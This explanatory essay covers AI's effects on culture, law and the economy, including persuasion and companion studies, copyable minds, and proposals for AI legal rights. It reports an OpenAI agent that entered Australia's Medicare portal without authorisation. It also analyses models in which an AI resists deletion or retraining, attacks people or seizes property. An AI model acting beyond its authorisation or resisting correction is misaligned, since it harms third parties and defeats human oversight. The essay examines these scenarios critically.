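Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. No effect on donations was detectable either. The participants had also agreed to a paid conversation with a stranger, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would give a campaign that much attention, and people may listen more to a friend or their doctor than to any stranger, human or AI.

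### AI as a friend

AI could become more like a friend, though. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to want AI companions because they would offer unlimited patience and affection, which few people can get from anyone they know. People pick up many of their beliefs from friends and partners, so an AI companion could influence what someone believes for years.

In a survey cited by *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), about three quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion. The paper's own survey covered 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional characters and other invented personalities, and 439 of them answered again about a year later. The heaviest users at the start tended to remain heavy users. At the follow-up, heavier use was associated with lower well-being, mainly because heavy users spent less time with other people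 in person.

The link between chatbot use and lower well-being was weak. If one user started out using chatbots one standard deviation more intensively than another (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ), the heavier user's continued use was associated with well-being only 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. The second survey measured chatbot use and time with other people at the same moment, so it can't show which affected the other. Lonely people may spend more time with chatbots because they are lonely.

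*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is good evidence against rapid harm to the average user, but it can't rule out slower harm, or harm to people who choose companions for themselves and keep them for years.

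China's rules on human-like AI interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their custom human-like agents ahead of the rules. A government that can regulate these services could also decide what the remaining AI companions may say. That power would protect citizens' influence over their culture only if they had influence over the government.

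### Who selects the ideas

People select ideas whenever they decide what to read, repeat or teach. As AI systems recommend and summarise more of what people read, they filter ideas before people see them, and authors start to write with these systems in mind. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its outbursts, journalists wrote about them, and these accounts became training data for later models. A few lines of instructions can produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. But people still did much of the selecting. They spread the story because it interested them, and AI companies now usually adjust their products to keep Sydney from reappearing.

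Academic peer review is a clearer case, because reviewers help decide which research gets published. Language models wrote or heavily edited 21% of the reviews for a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. Abdulhai and colleagues found that scores in these reviews averaged a point higher than in human ones. The reviews also focused less on whether a paper was clear or important, and more on whether others could reproduce the work or apply it on a larger scale.

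People also use AI to judge their own lives. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Its authors include two of Kulveit's co-authors and two researchers from Anthropic. The study looked at whether a conversation might disempower someone by giving them false beliefs, making moral judgements for them, or taking over actions that ought to express their own values. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated each of these three risks in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a severe case of false belief, an assistant might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot.

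More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a moderate case rated as severe would pass.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. When the researchers included moderate cases, they found some risk in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. These figures measure potential harm. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. The true figures may be higher, because users who regret sending a message that Claude wrote, for example, may never return to mention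 it.

Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average where users had apparently acted against their own values or accepted moral judgements that weren't really theirs. Regret was often among the signs that they had done so.

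If companies trained AI systems only to earn approval, these ratings would favour systems that mislead people in pleasant ways. But when the researchers tested a program that Anthropic uses in training to predict which answers people will prefer, it had little effect on how common disempowering answers were. Among the conversations that users rated, the share that were risky grew between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was due to a change in the models, in the users, or only in how much users were willing to confide.

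### From individuals to whole cultures

These studies show that AI can change what individuals write and believe. It would take several more steps to get from there to Kulveit and colleagues' much larger claim that whole cultures could stop serving people.

Hackenburg's team decided what its AI systems would argue for, so its results suggest that persuasive AI gives influence to whoever controls it. That could be rich campaigns, the companies that build the systems, or small charities if the technology becomes cheap. In each case, culture would remain under human control. If opposing campaigns had equally good systems, their effects might largely cancel out.

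Similarly, a culture can lose variety without becoming harmful. Printing helped make English spelling uniform, but English speakers still disagree about many things. The cases in the essay experiments where a model changed the author's conclusion are more worrying, but nobody has studied whether such changes affect what a community believes years later.

Small effects on individuals could still add up. A canvasser visits once, whereas some people consult an assistant every day, and no one has tested whether repeated conversations increase the 1.9-point effect that remained in Hackenburg's study. Opting out may also become harder as more of cultural life passes through AI, much as people often need a lawyer to deal with the legal system. The argument would have better evidence if a belief kept spreading through AI accounts even though its followers were visibly worse off and few people still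 promoted it.

Human culture could also lose influence even while thriving by its own standards. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have used modern tools to make more elaborate traditional art and strengthen ties between tribes, yet remain marginal in the countries around them. In a more extreme scenario, AI systems would compete to spread ideas that people could barely follow, and people would matter only as a resource for the competing systems.

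### Would money keep culture human?

Davidson accepts that AI will probably produce most of what people read and watch, but argues that people will decide what sells as long as they have most of the money. People exploited by AI content would visibly do badly and lose status, while those who chose content that helped them would prosper, and others would copy them. Because people have strong instincts against dying, an ideology that called for human extinction would find few customers.

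Kulveit answers that this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely forms them. If AI produced most of the culture, it would help determine what people wanted to spend money on. He gives the example of people in India and Pakistan with very little money who run anonymous accounts that influence right-wing debate in the United States. He thinks they even affect the views of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer.

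Davidson replies that people would still control the culture because they would own the AI systems that produced it. Duvenaud doubts that ownership would give them much control. People already produce clickbait for money, and the owners might be shareholders in companies that compete to produce the most irresistible clickbait. Humans could then own every system and still end up with a culture that no owner had wanted.

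Davidson's point about copying has another weakness. Today, someone who can't put down their phone may lose their job, and others can learn from that. If the same person lived on investments managed by an AI system, they could stay as rich and influential as before. The ratings in *Who's in Charge?* also suggest that people who have been misled may be quite satisfied. Davidson says his argument is not conclusive. He thinks very anti-human cultures could develop if people had already lost their wealth and legal protection, which could happen if losses in one part of society spread to others.

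Another of Davidson's readers thinks people could compete even if they paid for very little of the content. He points out that Louis XVI's court read Voltaire, whose ideas threatened it, because hardly anyone on its own side was as witty. With advanced AI, wit would no longer be scarce. If groups that wanted people to stay in charge funded 1% of the AI systems producing content, and their opponents funded the rest, both sides might produce work about as entertaining as people can enjoy, and audiences could then choose the message they preferred.

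Suppose AI systems produced a million hours of video a day, and only one per cent of it supported one side of a debate. That side would still have 10,000 hours of video, far more than anyone could watch, but it would have difficulty getting people to see it. If a recommendation system chose what each person saw, whoever controlled that system could hide all 10,000 hours without making any videos.

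## Which laws and institutions assume that minds cannot be copied or sped up?

AI can flood a country with video because every copy of an AI system can do whatever the first one does. Most laws assume that nobody can be copied this way. A person is in one place at a time, takes about two decades to grow up, and thinks at roughly the same speed as everyone else. Legislators seldom mention these facts because until now they have had no exceptions.

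*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) asks what would happen to familiar rights if minds could be copied or sped up. It considers digital minds, meaning AI systems whose interests would matter morally, as people's do. Anyone with enough hardware could copy such a mind exactly, so a population of them could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. Shulman and Bostrom also expect digital minds to think at least thousands of times faster than people, because computer chips run millions of times faster than nerve cells fire. That comparison is rough, since a program may need many steps for each thought. But even a tenfold difference would upset rules that depend on everyone thinking and acting at similar speeds.

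Some of the resulting problems would arise only if AI systems had rights. Others arise while AI is still property, and institutions already face a few of them.

### Votes, welfare and punishment

One person, one vote works partly because new voters take so long to produce. Parents who had children to win an election would have to wait eighteen years, and they couldn't control how the children voted. Suppose the law gave every copy of an AI system a vote, and one system doubled its number of copies every day. Starting from a single copy, it would have about 134 million votes after 27 days, and the copies would probably all vote the same way.

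The copies wouldn't all have to run at once, so hardware would limit this less than it seems. If each copy needed one minute to vote, a single computer could run 1,440 voters in a day, and about 93,000 computers could run all 134 million copies. A court would have to decide whether a copy that is stored but not running still counts as a resident.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies of themselves might have to share one vote with the copies. The 134 million copies would then have a single vote between them, and copying would gain no extra votes. But officials would have to tell a copy from a new person. An owner could evade the rule by altering each copy slightly, or by training new systems that were copies of nobody but held the same opinions. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once someone can mass-produce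 minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of such minds.

A forum reply, *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, argues that the original propositions are too conservative and too anthropomorphic because they adapt the spirit of human rights declarations to a world where the concepts behind those declarations may no longer apply. For example, if minds could split, merge and pause, there might be no definite number of voters to count.

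The freedom to have children is also compatible with guaranteed welfare because people have few children, and have them slowly. Suppose a country of 50 million people spends £500 billion a year on a basic income, or £10,000 per person. By the 30th day of doubling, the AI system has about 1.07 billion copies. If each copy has the same claim as a person, everyone's income falls to about £445 a year. A person could not live well on that, though a digital mind might. Dividing the money by how much good it does could leave people with even less, since the sum that keeps one person alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

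A government could protect people's income by favouring them over digital minds, which looks like discrimination, or by restricting copying, which would violate reproductive freedom if the same limits were placed on people having children. Shulman and Bostrom defend restrictions by imagining that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. They think governments would soon ration births, or make parents deposit enough money to support each child before creating it. They argue that if we would accept such rules for people with that ability, we may also apply them to digital minds.

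This is a good argument against the strong claim, because it describes rules that could protect people in a world with billions of copies. But they would have to be in place before the copies could vote, since 134 million new voters could repeal a quota.

Punishment deters people because each person has only one life and wants to keep it. Suppose a thousand copies of an AI system each try to steal £1 million. Ten succeed, and the police delete the other 990. The survivors have £10 million and can replace the deleted copies that afternoon. Prison would work no better, because a mind running a thousand times faster than a person would experience a ten-year sentence as 10,000 years, and would experience none of it if its jailers paused it.

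Bostrom and Shulman suggest aiming penalties at the copies' shared goals or at their creators. They also think related copies might share responsibility, much as the law holds a person responsible for what they did last year. That seems fair for copies made the day before the crime, but it would be harsh on a copy that had split off ten years earlier and knew nothing about it.

### Contracts and identity

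An AI system that is property can't vote, claim benefits or go to prison. A company that owns a billion copies has no more votes than its human shareholders do, but the copies can negotiate, sign documents and speak for it.

Contract law assumes that the parties, or at least their lawyers, have time to read what they agree to. Suppose a household's AI agent makes 200 small contracts a day, and the law gives customers fourteen days to cancel each one. At any moment the family could cancel 2,800 contracts that nobody in the house had read.

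Copying also affects bargaining. If a customer negotiates through a widely sold AI model, the seller can buy the same model and rehearse the negotiation ten thousand times to learn what it will accept. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a weakness found this way would be exploitable in every copy.

AI could also make some agreements easier. Two governments that distrust each other could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI system that enforces a deal whose terms require too much judgement to write into an ordinary contract. This would fail if one side could hide a flaw in the system from the other. A separate question is whether AI systems should be able to own property or make contracts themselves.

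Speed could also make people's savings less secure. Bostrom and Shulman observe that if wars, revolutions and confiscations happened as often in digital time as they have in human time, nobody could expect to get through a normal human lifespan undisturbed. If a society confiscates property once a century and AI makes its history run a hundred times faster, someone who lives to eighty will face about eighty confiscations. In this extreme case, society would go through two centuries of change while a parliament spent two years on a bill.

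Identity checks depend on each face and voice belonging to one person and being hard to imitate. A bank clerk who recognises a customer's voice on the telephone relies on this. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, expect traditional checks to become increasingly inadequate as AI makes convincing fakes of real people and helps invent people who don't exist.

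### Who answers for an agent's act?

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a government portal without authorisation. The portal holds statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

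No court can fine or imprison the agent. OpenAI, which had asked the agent for research, says it did not intend the break-in. That matters because guilt under computer-crime laws often depends on what the intruder knew or meant to do. In October the Australian government was still considering whether the breach was illegal.

Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, thinks this kind of difficulty is fundamental. In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), he argues that an autonomous AI system is not a legal person, has no intentions that the law can recognise, and does not respond to the threat of punishment. He concludes that neither "legal" nor "illegal" applies to what it does.

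But the law already deals with harm from things that aren't legal persons. A dog's owner may have to pay if the dog bites someone, and a manufacturer may have to pay if its kettle explodes. In the Australian case, there was also little doubt about whom to question. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) describes how Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company should have handled its responsibilities better. His apology doesn't settle who is legally liable.

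It was much harder to find out that anything had happened, whereas someone bitten by a dog knows at once. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of its agents' evaluation and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

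Copying also makes rare misbehaviour common. Suppose one research task in ten million ends in a break-in. A person doing ten tasks a day would take about 2,700 years to do that many, but a company running three billion tasks could expect 300 break-ins. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. If liability depended on whether the company should have foreseen each break-in, the cases would occupy courts for years. A simpler law would make the company pay for the damage whether or not it had been careless.

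That would work only when a victim could find the operator and the operator could pay. Veitch's argument is more convincing for the decentralised agents he describes, which manage their own money and run on networks that no single company controls. There might be nobody to summon if one of them entered a portal.

Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. It is also considering a duty to report AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Such a duty would deal with the delay between August and September, but not with breaches that a company never notices.

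### When effort no longer limits demand

Many institutions can stay open to everyone because using them takes effort. Anybody may sue a landlord or comment on a proposed regulation, but few people will give up a weekend to do it without a good reason. Keep The Future Human's chapter on the current path to AGI warns that social systems can depend on activities remaining costly, and raises the question of what would happen to the courts if lawsuits were nearly free to file.

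Suppose someone thinks they have a probability $p$ of winning a claim worth $V$, and filing it costs them $c$ in time and money. They gain on average by filing when

$$p > \frac{c}{V}.$$

A £1,000 claim that takes £200 worth of effort to prepare is worth filing only if it has at least a 20% chance of success. If an AI system can prepare it for £2, a 0.2% chance is enough, but a judge still needs as long to hear it. If a court that can hear 1,000 cases a year starts to receive 3,000, its backlog grows by 2,000 a year, and after five years a new claimant has to wait ten years.

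Some of the additional claims would come from tenants who had strong cases but whose two jobs left them no time to file under the old system. Easier filing would help these tenants, at least until the queue became too long.

Fake comments could flood public consultations even before large language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Many of the fakes repeated the same wording, but a language model could word each one differently, making them harder for officials to spot.

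Software companies record every change to their code, which makes them a good place to measure overload. A programmer proposes a change by submitting a pull request, which a colleague normally checks before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

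Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI tools and kept rising with practice, so the company approached its target in the tenth month. By the end, its records attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, and each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to check. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review. Human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment.

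The effect on quality was smaller than this might suggest, since the company undid or repaired completed changes no more often than before. But the size of the gain from AI is uncertain, because this is one enthusiastic company that put no limit on its developers' use of AI, and the developers chose when to start.

Studies of other code suggest a similar strain on reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code took human reviewers 11.8% more rounds than code written by people. If that held at He and colleagues' company, twice as many pull requests would mean more than twice as many rounds of review. Some projects seem to respond by skipping review. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. Projects approved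 such work faster, and with less scrutiny, when it came from people with little stake in the code than when it came from core members. Reviewers may have been overloaded, but the tasks may also have been easier.

### Four proposed repairs

Proof of personhood is a credential showing that an account belongs to one living human being, ideally without revealing which one. It could have limited the 2017 consultation to one comment per person. But it can't show that the person wrote or believes the comment, and a campaign could pay people to use their credentials. Bullock and colleagues suggest systems that combine biometric data with cryptography, along with "identity escrow" services that let people reveal only what a situation requires. They also warn that powerful identity checks could turn into constant tracking. And if courts and benefit offices required the credential, anyone who couldn't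 get it would lose access to both.

Agent identification would give each AI agent a label, much like a number plate, naming the person or company responsible for it. With such a label, Services Australia might have learned in June whose agent had been in its portal, provided that its staff noticed the visit and the agent displayed the label. Someone planning a crime would remove the label, so websites would have to turn away unlabelled agents. To do that, they would need to distinguish unlabelled agents from people, which again requires proof of personhood.

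Fees would restore some of the cost that AI removes. Suppose the court in the earlier example charges a £200 deposit and returns it to claimants who win. Leaving aside the £2, a £1,000 claim is now worth filing if

$$1000p > 200(1-p), \qquad \text{that is, if } p > \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

This is close to the old threshold of 20%. People with strong cases would usually get their money back, but they would still need to have £200 in the first place. Shulman and Bostrom's deposit for each new digital mind works on the same principle. A fee is harder to defend in a public consultation, because the government would be selling the right to be heard.

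AI could also do the reviewing. In a study by He and colleagues, quality held up as automated review expanded, which is encouraging. But code review also teaches programmers how their colleagues' work fits together, and a count of faulty changes would not show the loss of that knowledge. In a dispute, both sides have reason to manipulate the reviewer. A claimant could test a thousand drafts on a copy of the court's screening system and submit the one it rated highest.

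Faster screening may only shift the delay to the officials who have to act on the results. Bullock and colleagues mention a tax department whose fraud-detection model correctly identified firms that didn't exist. Officials had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings and followed them up slowly and inconsistently.

The social network X uses a system called Community Notes to add context to posts. It gives more weight to a note if people from different ends of the political spectrum find it helpful. A thousand identical accounts would therefore have little extra influence, although someone who controlled accounts on both sides could still manipulate the result. Public consultations could use the same idea and look for agreement between groups that usually disagree, instead of counting comments.

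### An overwhelmed state or an all-seeing one

Bullock and colleagues argue that free societies occupy what Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call a "narrow corridor" between a state too weak to keep order or protect rights and one too powerful for its people to resist. Bullock and colleagues think AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side.

Governments can regulate only what they can measure. Billions of AI agents might produce more transactions than officials could follow and help their users build financial structures that no outsider understands. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* predicts that slower governments will either fragment or retreat to a few core functions.

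A government that used AI to keep up might detect too many violations of its laws. Lawmakers have been able to pass strict rules partly because nobody had time to enforce them all. Human drivers often roll slowly through a stop sign at an empty junction, and police officers usually let it go. Tesla's self-driving software had a feature that did the same, and in 2022 the US road-safety regulator had the company recall it. If AI monitored every junction, the state could punish human drivers for it every time. Bullock and colleagues see a possible benefit, since automatic enforcement would expose badly written laws and put pressure on legislators to change them.

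Bostrom and Shulman propose that an AI inspector could search a private computer, report only whether it had found a crime, and then erase its memory of everything else. If its code were public, people could check that it did nothing more. The inspector would protect people's privacy from a government with reasonable laws, but in a country where dissent is a crime, it would find dissidents as well as it finds other offenders.

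The same government could monitor some people too closely and others not closely enough. In the United States, people who claim a tax credit for low earners are audited at a high rate, partly because their returns are simple enough for an old rules-based program to check. Bullock and colleagues hope that better AI would treat these people more fairly and handle the complicated returns of the rich. But the rich could use equally good AI to make their returns more complicated.

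## Could people and AI systems live together by trade and shared law?

According to trade theory, two parties can both gain by exchanging work even if one of them is better at every task. This suggests that people would still have something to offer machines that do everything better. A legal system that protects those exchanges may give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

Anyone who sells to an AI system owned by a firm is selling to the firm. An independent system would have its own money and goals. The gains from trade are calculated the same way in both cases, but only an independent system could have its own conflicts with people. Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, expect most AI agents to keep acting for human owners, because agents built to pursue their own survival would be risky and of little economic use.

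### How the weaker party gains

Suppose an AI system can produce 100 units of food or 1,000 units of software in an hour, while a person can produce one unit of either. To make a unit of food, the AI has to give up ten units of software, while the person gives up only one. Both gain if the person makes food and trades it for anything between one and ten units of software. If they trade it for four, the person ends the hour with four units of software instead of one, and the AI gives up four units for the food instead of ten.

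Economists say a person has a comparative advantage in a task when they would give up less than the AI by doing it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a law review article by a legal scholar and a philosopher, applies this idea to an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. The AI could maintain its own servers better than any technician. But there are infinitely many primes to search for, and steering a repair robot would take computing power away from the search, so the AI might prefer to hire a technician and pay with something like a vaccine formula. A more capable AI would lose more by doing its own repairs, which could make the technician more valuable to it.

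### What copying does to pay

In the food example, the AI had a limited number of hours. If its owner can copy it, the owner will add copies as long as each one earns more than it costs to run, and each new copy lowers the price of what they all produce. If a copy costs $1 an hour to run, the price of food falls until 100 units sell for $1. A person who makes one unit an hour then earns a cent an hour.

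She still has a comparative advantage in food, because an hour of producing it earns her a cent and an hour of making software would earn her only a tenth of a cent. She also gains from trade, because that cent buys ten units of software and she could have made only one in the same hour. But being better off than she would be without trade doesn't guarantee that she earns enough to live on. If she works ten hours a day, she has ten cents to cover her food, rent and heating.

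Her pay would be higher if something limited the number of copies. If chips were so scarce that an hour of a copy's work sold for $500, a person who did a hundredth as much in an hour would earn $5. This is Restrepo's wage result: pay depends on the price of the compute that could replace the worker.

It also matters whether people need the resource that is scarce. Suppose an AI-controlled robot uses an hour of chip time and one kilowatt-hour of electricity to repair a server. A technician doing the same job uses no chips, but her food, heating and transport take ten kilowatt-hours. If chip time costs $5 an hour and electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the robot costs $5.10 and the technician can live on $1, so she and her employer both gain from a wage of $3. If chip time falls to one cent an hour and electricity rises to $1 a kilowatt-hour, the robot costs $1.01 and the technician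 needs $10, so any wage she could live on is more than the robot costs.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails in the second case, where AI would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. They hope that powerful AI would end the energy shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors. A commenter on the forum post *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which shares the article's title, doubts that a shortage of computing power would last either. As chips become more efficient, they may need very little energy to do more computation than a human brain does. This doubt is hard to dismiss, because people would need chips to stay scarce for as long as they needed work, and every chipmaker would be trying to make more.

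### When peace pays better than war

Salib and Goldstein's main concern is an AI system whose goals differ from its owner's and which might win a fight with people but couldn't be sure of it. Under present law its owner may delete or retrain it at any time. A company would gladly replace a system that shared 40% of its goals with one that shared 80%. The system would then fail at whatever it was trying to do, so it has a reason to resist. Since police and governments would support the owner, it also has a reason to disable people in general. Each side can attack the other or ignore it:

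| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People ignore AI** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The numbers are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter. If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If it doesn't attack, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. Attacking is better for people in both cases, and the same is true for the AI, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Threats of punishment don't deter the AI, because it already expects its owner to delete it.

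A right not to be deleted would be a fragile remedy. In the model, people who respect this right can still make the AI work for them, but they get 3,500 instead of 5,000 and the AI gets 1,500 instead of nothing. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting for 1,000. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than 1,000 to make the AI obey. They would then have less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that AI would trust a promise to respect this right, since people would lose something by keeping it.

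They propose that AI systems should have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already do. A contract not to attack would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court could enforce a contract to supply a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each side gains 3 from such an exchange, far less than 5,000. But an attack ends the game, whereas trade can continue, and after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained 5,001.

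With these rights in place, each side does best to trade if it expects the other to trade, but it still does best to attack if it expects an attack. Peace therefore depends on each side expecting the other to trade. Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant the rights early, while AI is too weak to be dangerous, to show that people intend to trade.

The calculation also assumes that both sides are patient, as cooperation between the two rival governments did. The article doesn't discount later gains, and says that doing so would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. This is true only for very patient parties. If each exchange is worth a fraction $\delta$ of the one before it, even an endless series is worth only

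$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta},$$

which is more than 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, an AI would have to value a gain next year at more than 80% of the same gain today. With one a month, it would have to value it at more than 99%. An AI that expected people to have nothing to sell in ten years would have a further reason to attack.

There is some evidence that trade discourages violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. They also cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. But the groups in these studies had broadly similar abilities, and both would continue to have things to sell.

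### As AI becomes stronger

War is wasteful, which gives even a strong AI some reason to bargain. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects to get 40% of the original resources by fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40%.

Suppose instead that AI is 99% certain to win a war that would destroy only 1% of resources. By fighting, the AI can expect to end up with about 98% of all resources, and people with about 1%. Peace is still better for both, but only if people accept between 1% and 2% of all resources. If the economy were the size of today's, most people would starve on that share. If it were a hundred times as large, 2% would make people about twice as rich as they are now, though they would have very little influence.

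Salib and Goldstein suggest making war more damaging to AI. An emergency system might cripple the production of advanced chips, which AI would need more than people do. If it raised the share of resources a war would destroy from 1% to 10%, the most people could hope to get by bargaining would rise from about 2% to about 11%. The threat would work only if the AI believed it and couldn't disable the system first.

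Legal rights could make AI more powerful, since a system that can earn and save can buy chips, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AI systems to improve their own abilities without human oversight, and they oppose giving AI a right to privacy or to copy itself. They would base penalties on how much a violation helped a system become uncontrollable, even if the violation had not yet caused harm.

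They also argue that granting rights would not make war more likely, but this follows from their assumption that war is practically certain without rights. If companies could keep such systems under control by technical means for another ten years, letting the systems build up wealth during that time might increase the danger.

### Why not take everything?

According to the expropriation objection, people whose work had become worthless would still own valuable land, shares and power stations but would be unable to defend them. Any AI system that wanted more resources could gain by taking this property. Salib and Goldstein agree that their proposal would fail if AI had no use for human work.

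Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, thinks people's property could be safe even if AI systems were strong enough to take it. He points out that Alaska has about $1 trillion of wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could change the constitution to take it, and could easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. He thinks they don't, mainly because a seizure would destroy trust in property everywhere, and people would stop working and investing. If AI systems owned property under the same laws as people, any system that helped to rob people would risk losing its own property next. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, similarly argues that people's shares and state payments will be worth something only if AI systems benefit from keeping the legal system.

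A small amount of fear might be enough. Imagine that ten equally strong AI systems own 90% of everything between them and people own the other 10%. If the systems took people's property and divided it equally, each would go from 9% to 10%. But suppose the theft also gave each system a probability $q$ of later losing everything to the others. Taking part would pay only if

$$10(1-q) > 9, \qquad \text{that is, if } q < 10\%.$$

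If people owned only 1%, the theft would be profitable only if $q$ was below 1%. In this respect people would become safer as they became relatively poorer, because there would be less to gain by robbing them.

However, $q$ could be close to zero if every AI system understood that only people would lose their property. Assadi replies that an alliance of AI systems against people is just one of many possible alliances, and that denying AI systems rights would make it a more obvious one. He notes that slave revolts have often led to massacres of free people.

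One of Assadi's own examples supports the objection, though. In the 1830s the US government took the land of the Cherokee and other tribes with which it had made treaties. He considers it a serious drawback that other tribes then had less reason to trust American offers. But white Americans still trusted their own property deeds. A society can rob one group and keep everyone else's property secure if it is clear enough who belongs to that group.

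Rivalry between AI systems would also stop protecting people if one system overtook all the others, because it would no longer need to reassure its rivals. Assadi estimates a 5–10% chance of runaway software improvement, which might produce such a system. Several systems that could coordinate perfectly would be just as dangerous, but he expects AI systems to keep hiding information from one another and doubting one another's promises.

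Assadi adds that Amazon is vastly better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet doesn't take his property. But the ice cream seller is protected by courts and police that Amazon doesn't run. If AI systems staffed the courts and police, people would need some other reason to expect those institutions to protect them. Assadi accepts that shared law matters. In nineteenth-century Tasmania, where British settlers and the native people had no common legal system, the settlers killed many of them, removed the survivors and took the island. He therefore thinks people would be safer if AI joined the economy gradually than if a powerful society of AI systems appeared suddenly.

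People could also lose most of their wealth legally, for example through taxes. Foreign companies and immigrants usually can't vote, but Salib and Goldstein observe that few governments tax them into ruin, because doing so would destroy the benefits of trading with them. That incentive would not protect people who have nothing to sell.

AI systems might also leave people alone because they cared about them, even without rivalry and even if people weren't useful. Kindness would take a smaller share of AI's resources as it grew richer, so even a weak preference for people's welfare might be enough. Assadi writes that the values of most leading AI models seem closer to his own than the average person's are. But what a model writes while people control it is weak evidence of how it would behave if they didn't.

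A weak preference could also lead AI to keep only a few people alive, or keep everyone fed but powerless. If people's safety depended on AI caring about them, trade and law would no longer be enough. Someone would have to build AI that valued people in general, which is harder than building AI that obeys its owners.

### Owners and independent systems

If AI systems remain property, the expropriation objection applies instead to their owners, who could use them to seize power in the kind of AI-enabled coup that worries Davidson. Giving AI systems legal rights would not help if they still did whatever their owners wanted.

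Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that AI's lack of basic legal rights is an obstacle to a good future for people. But those rights would also change who receives the income from AI, whose profits now go to shareholders, including pension funds. If AI systems kept their own wages, a company could recover its training costs only from systems that chose to repay it. Assadi thinks this would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. The same arrangement might also encourage companies to train systems that handed over every dollar, which would leave those systems independent in name only.

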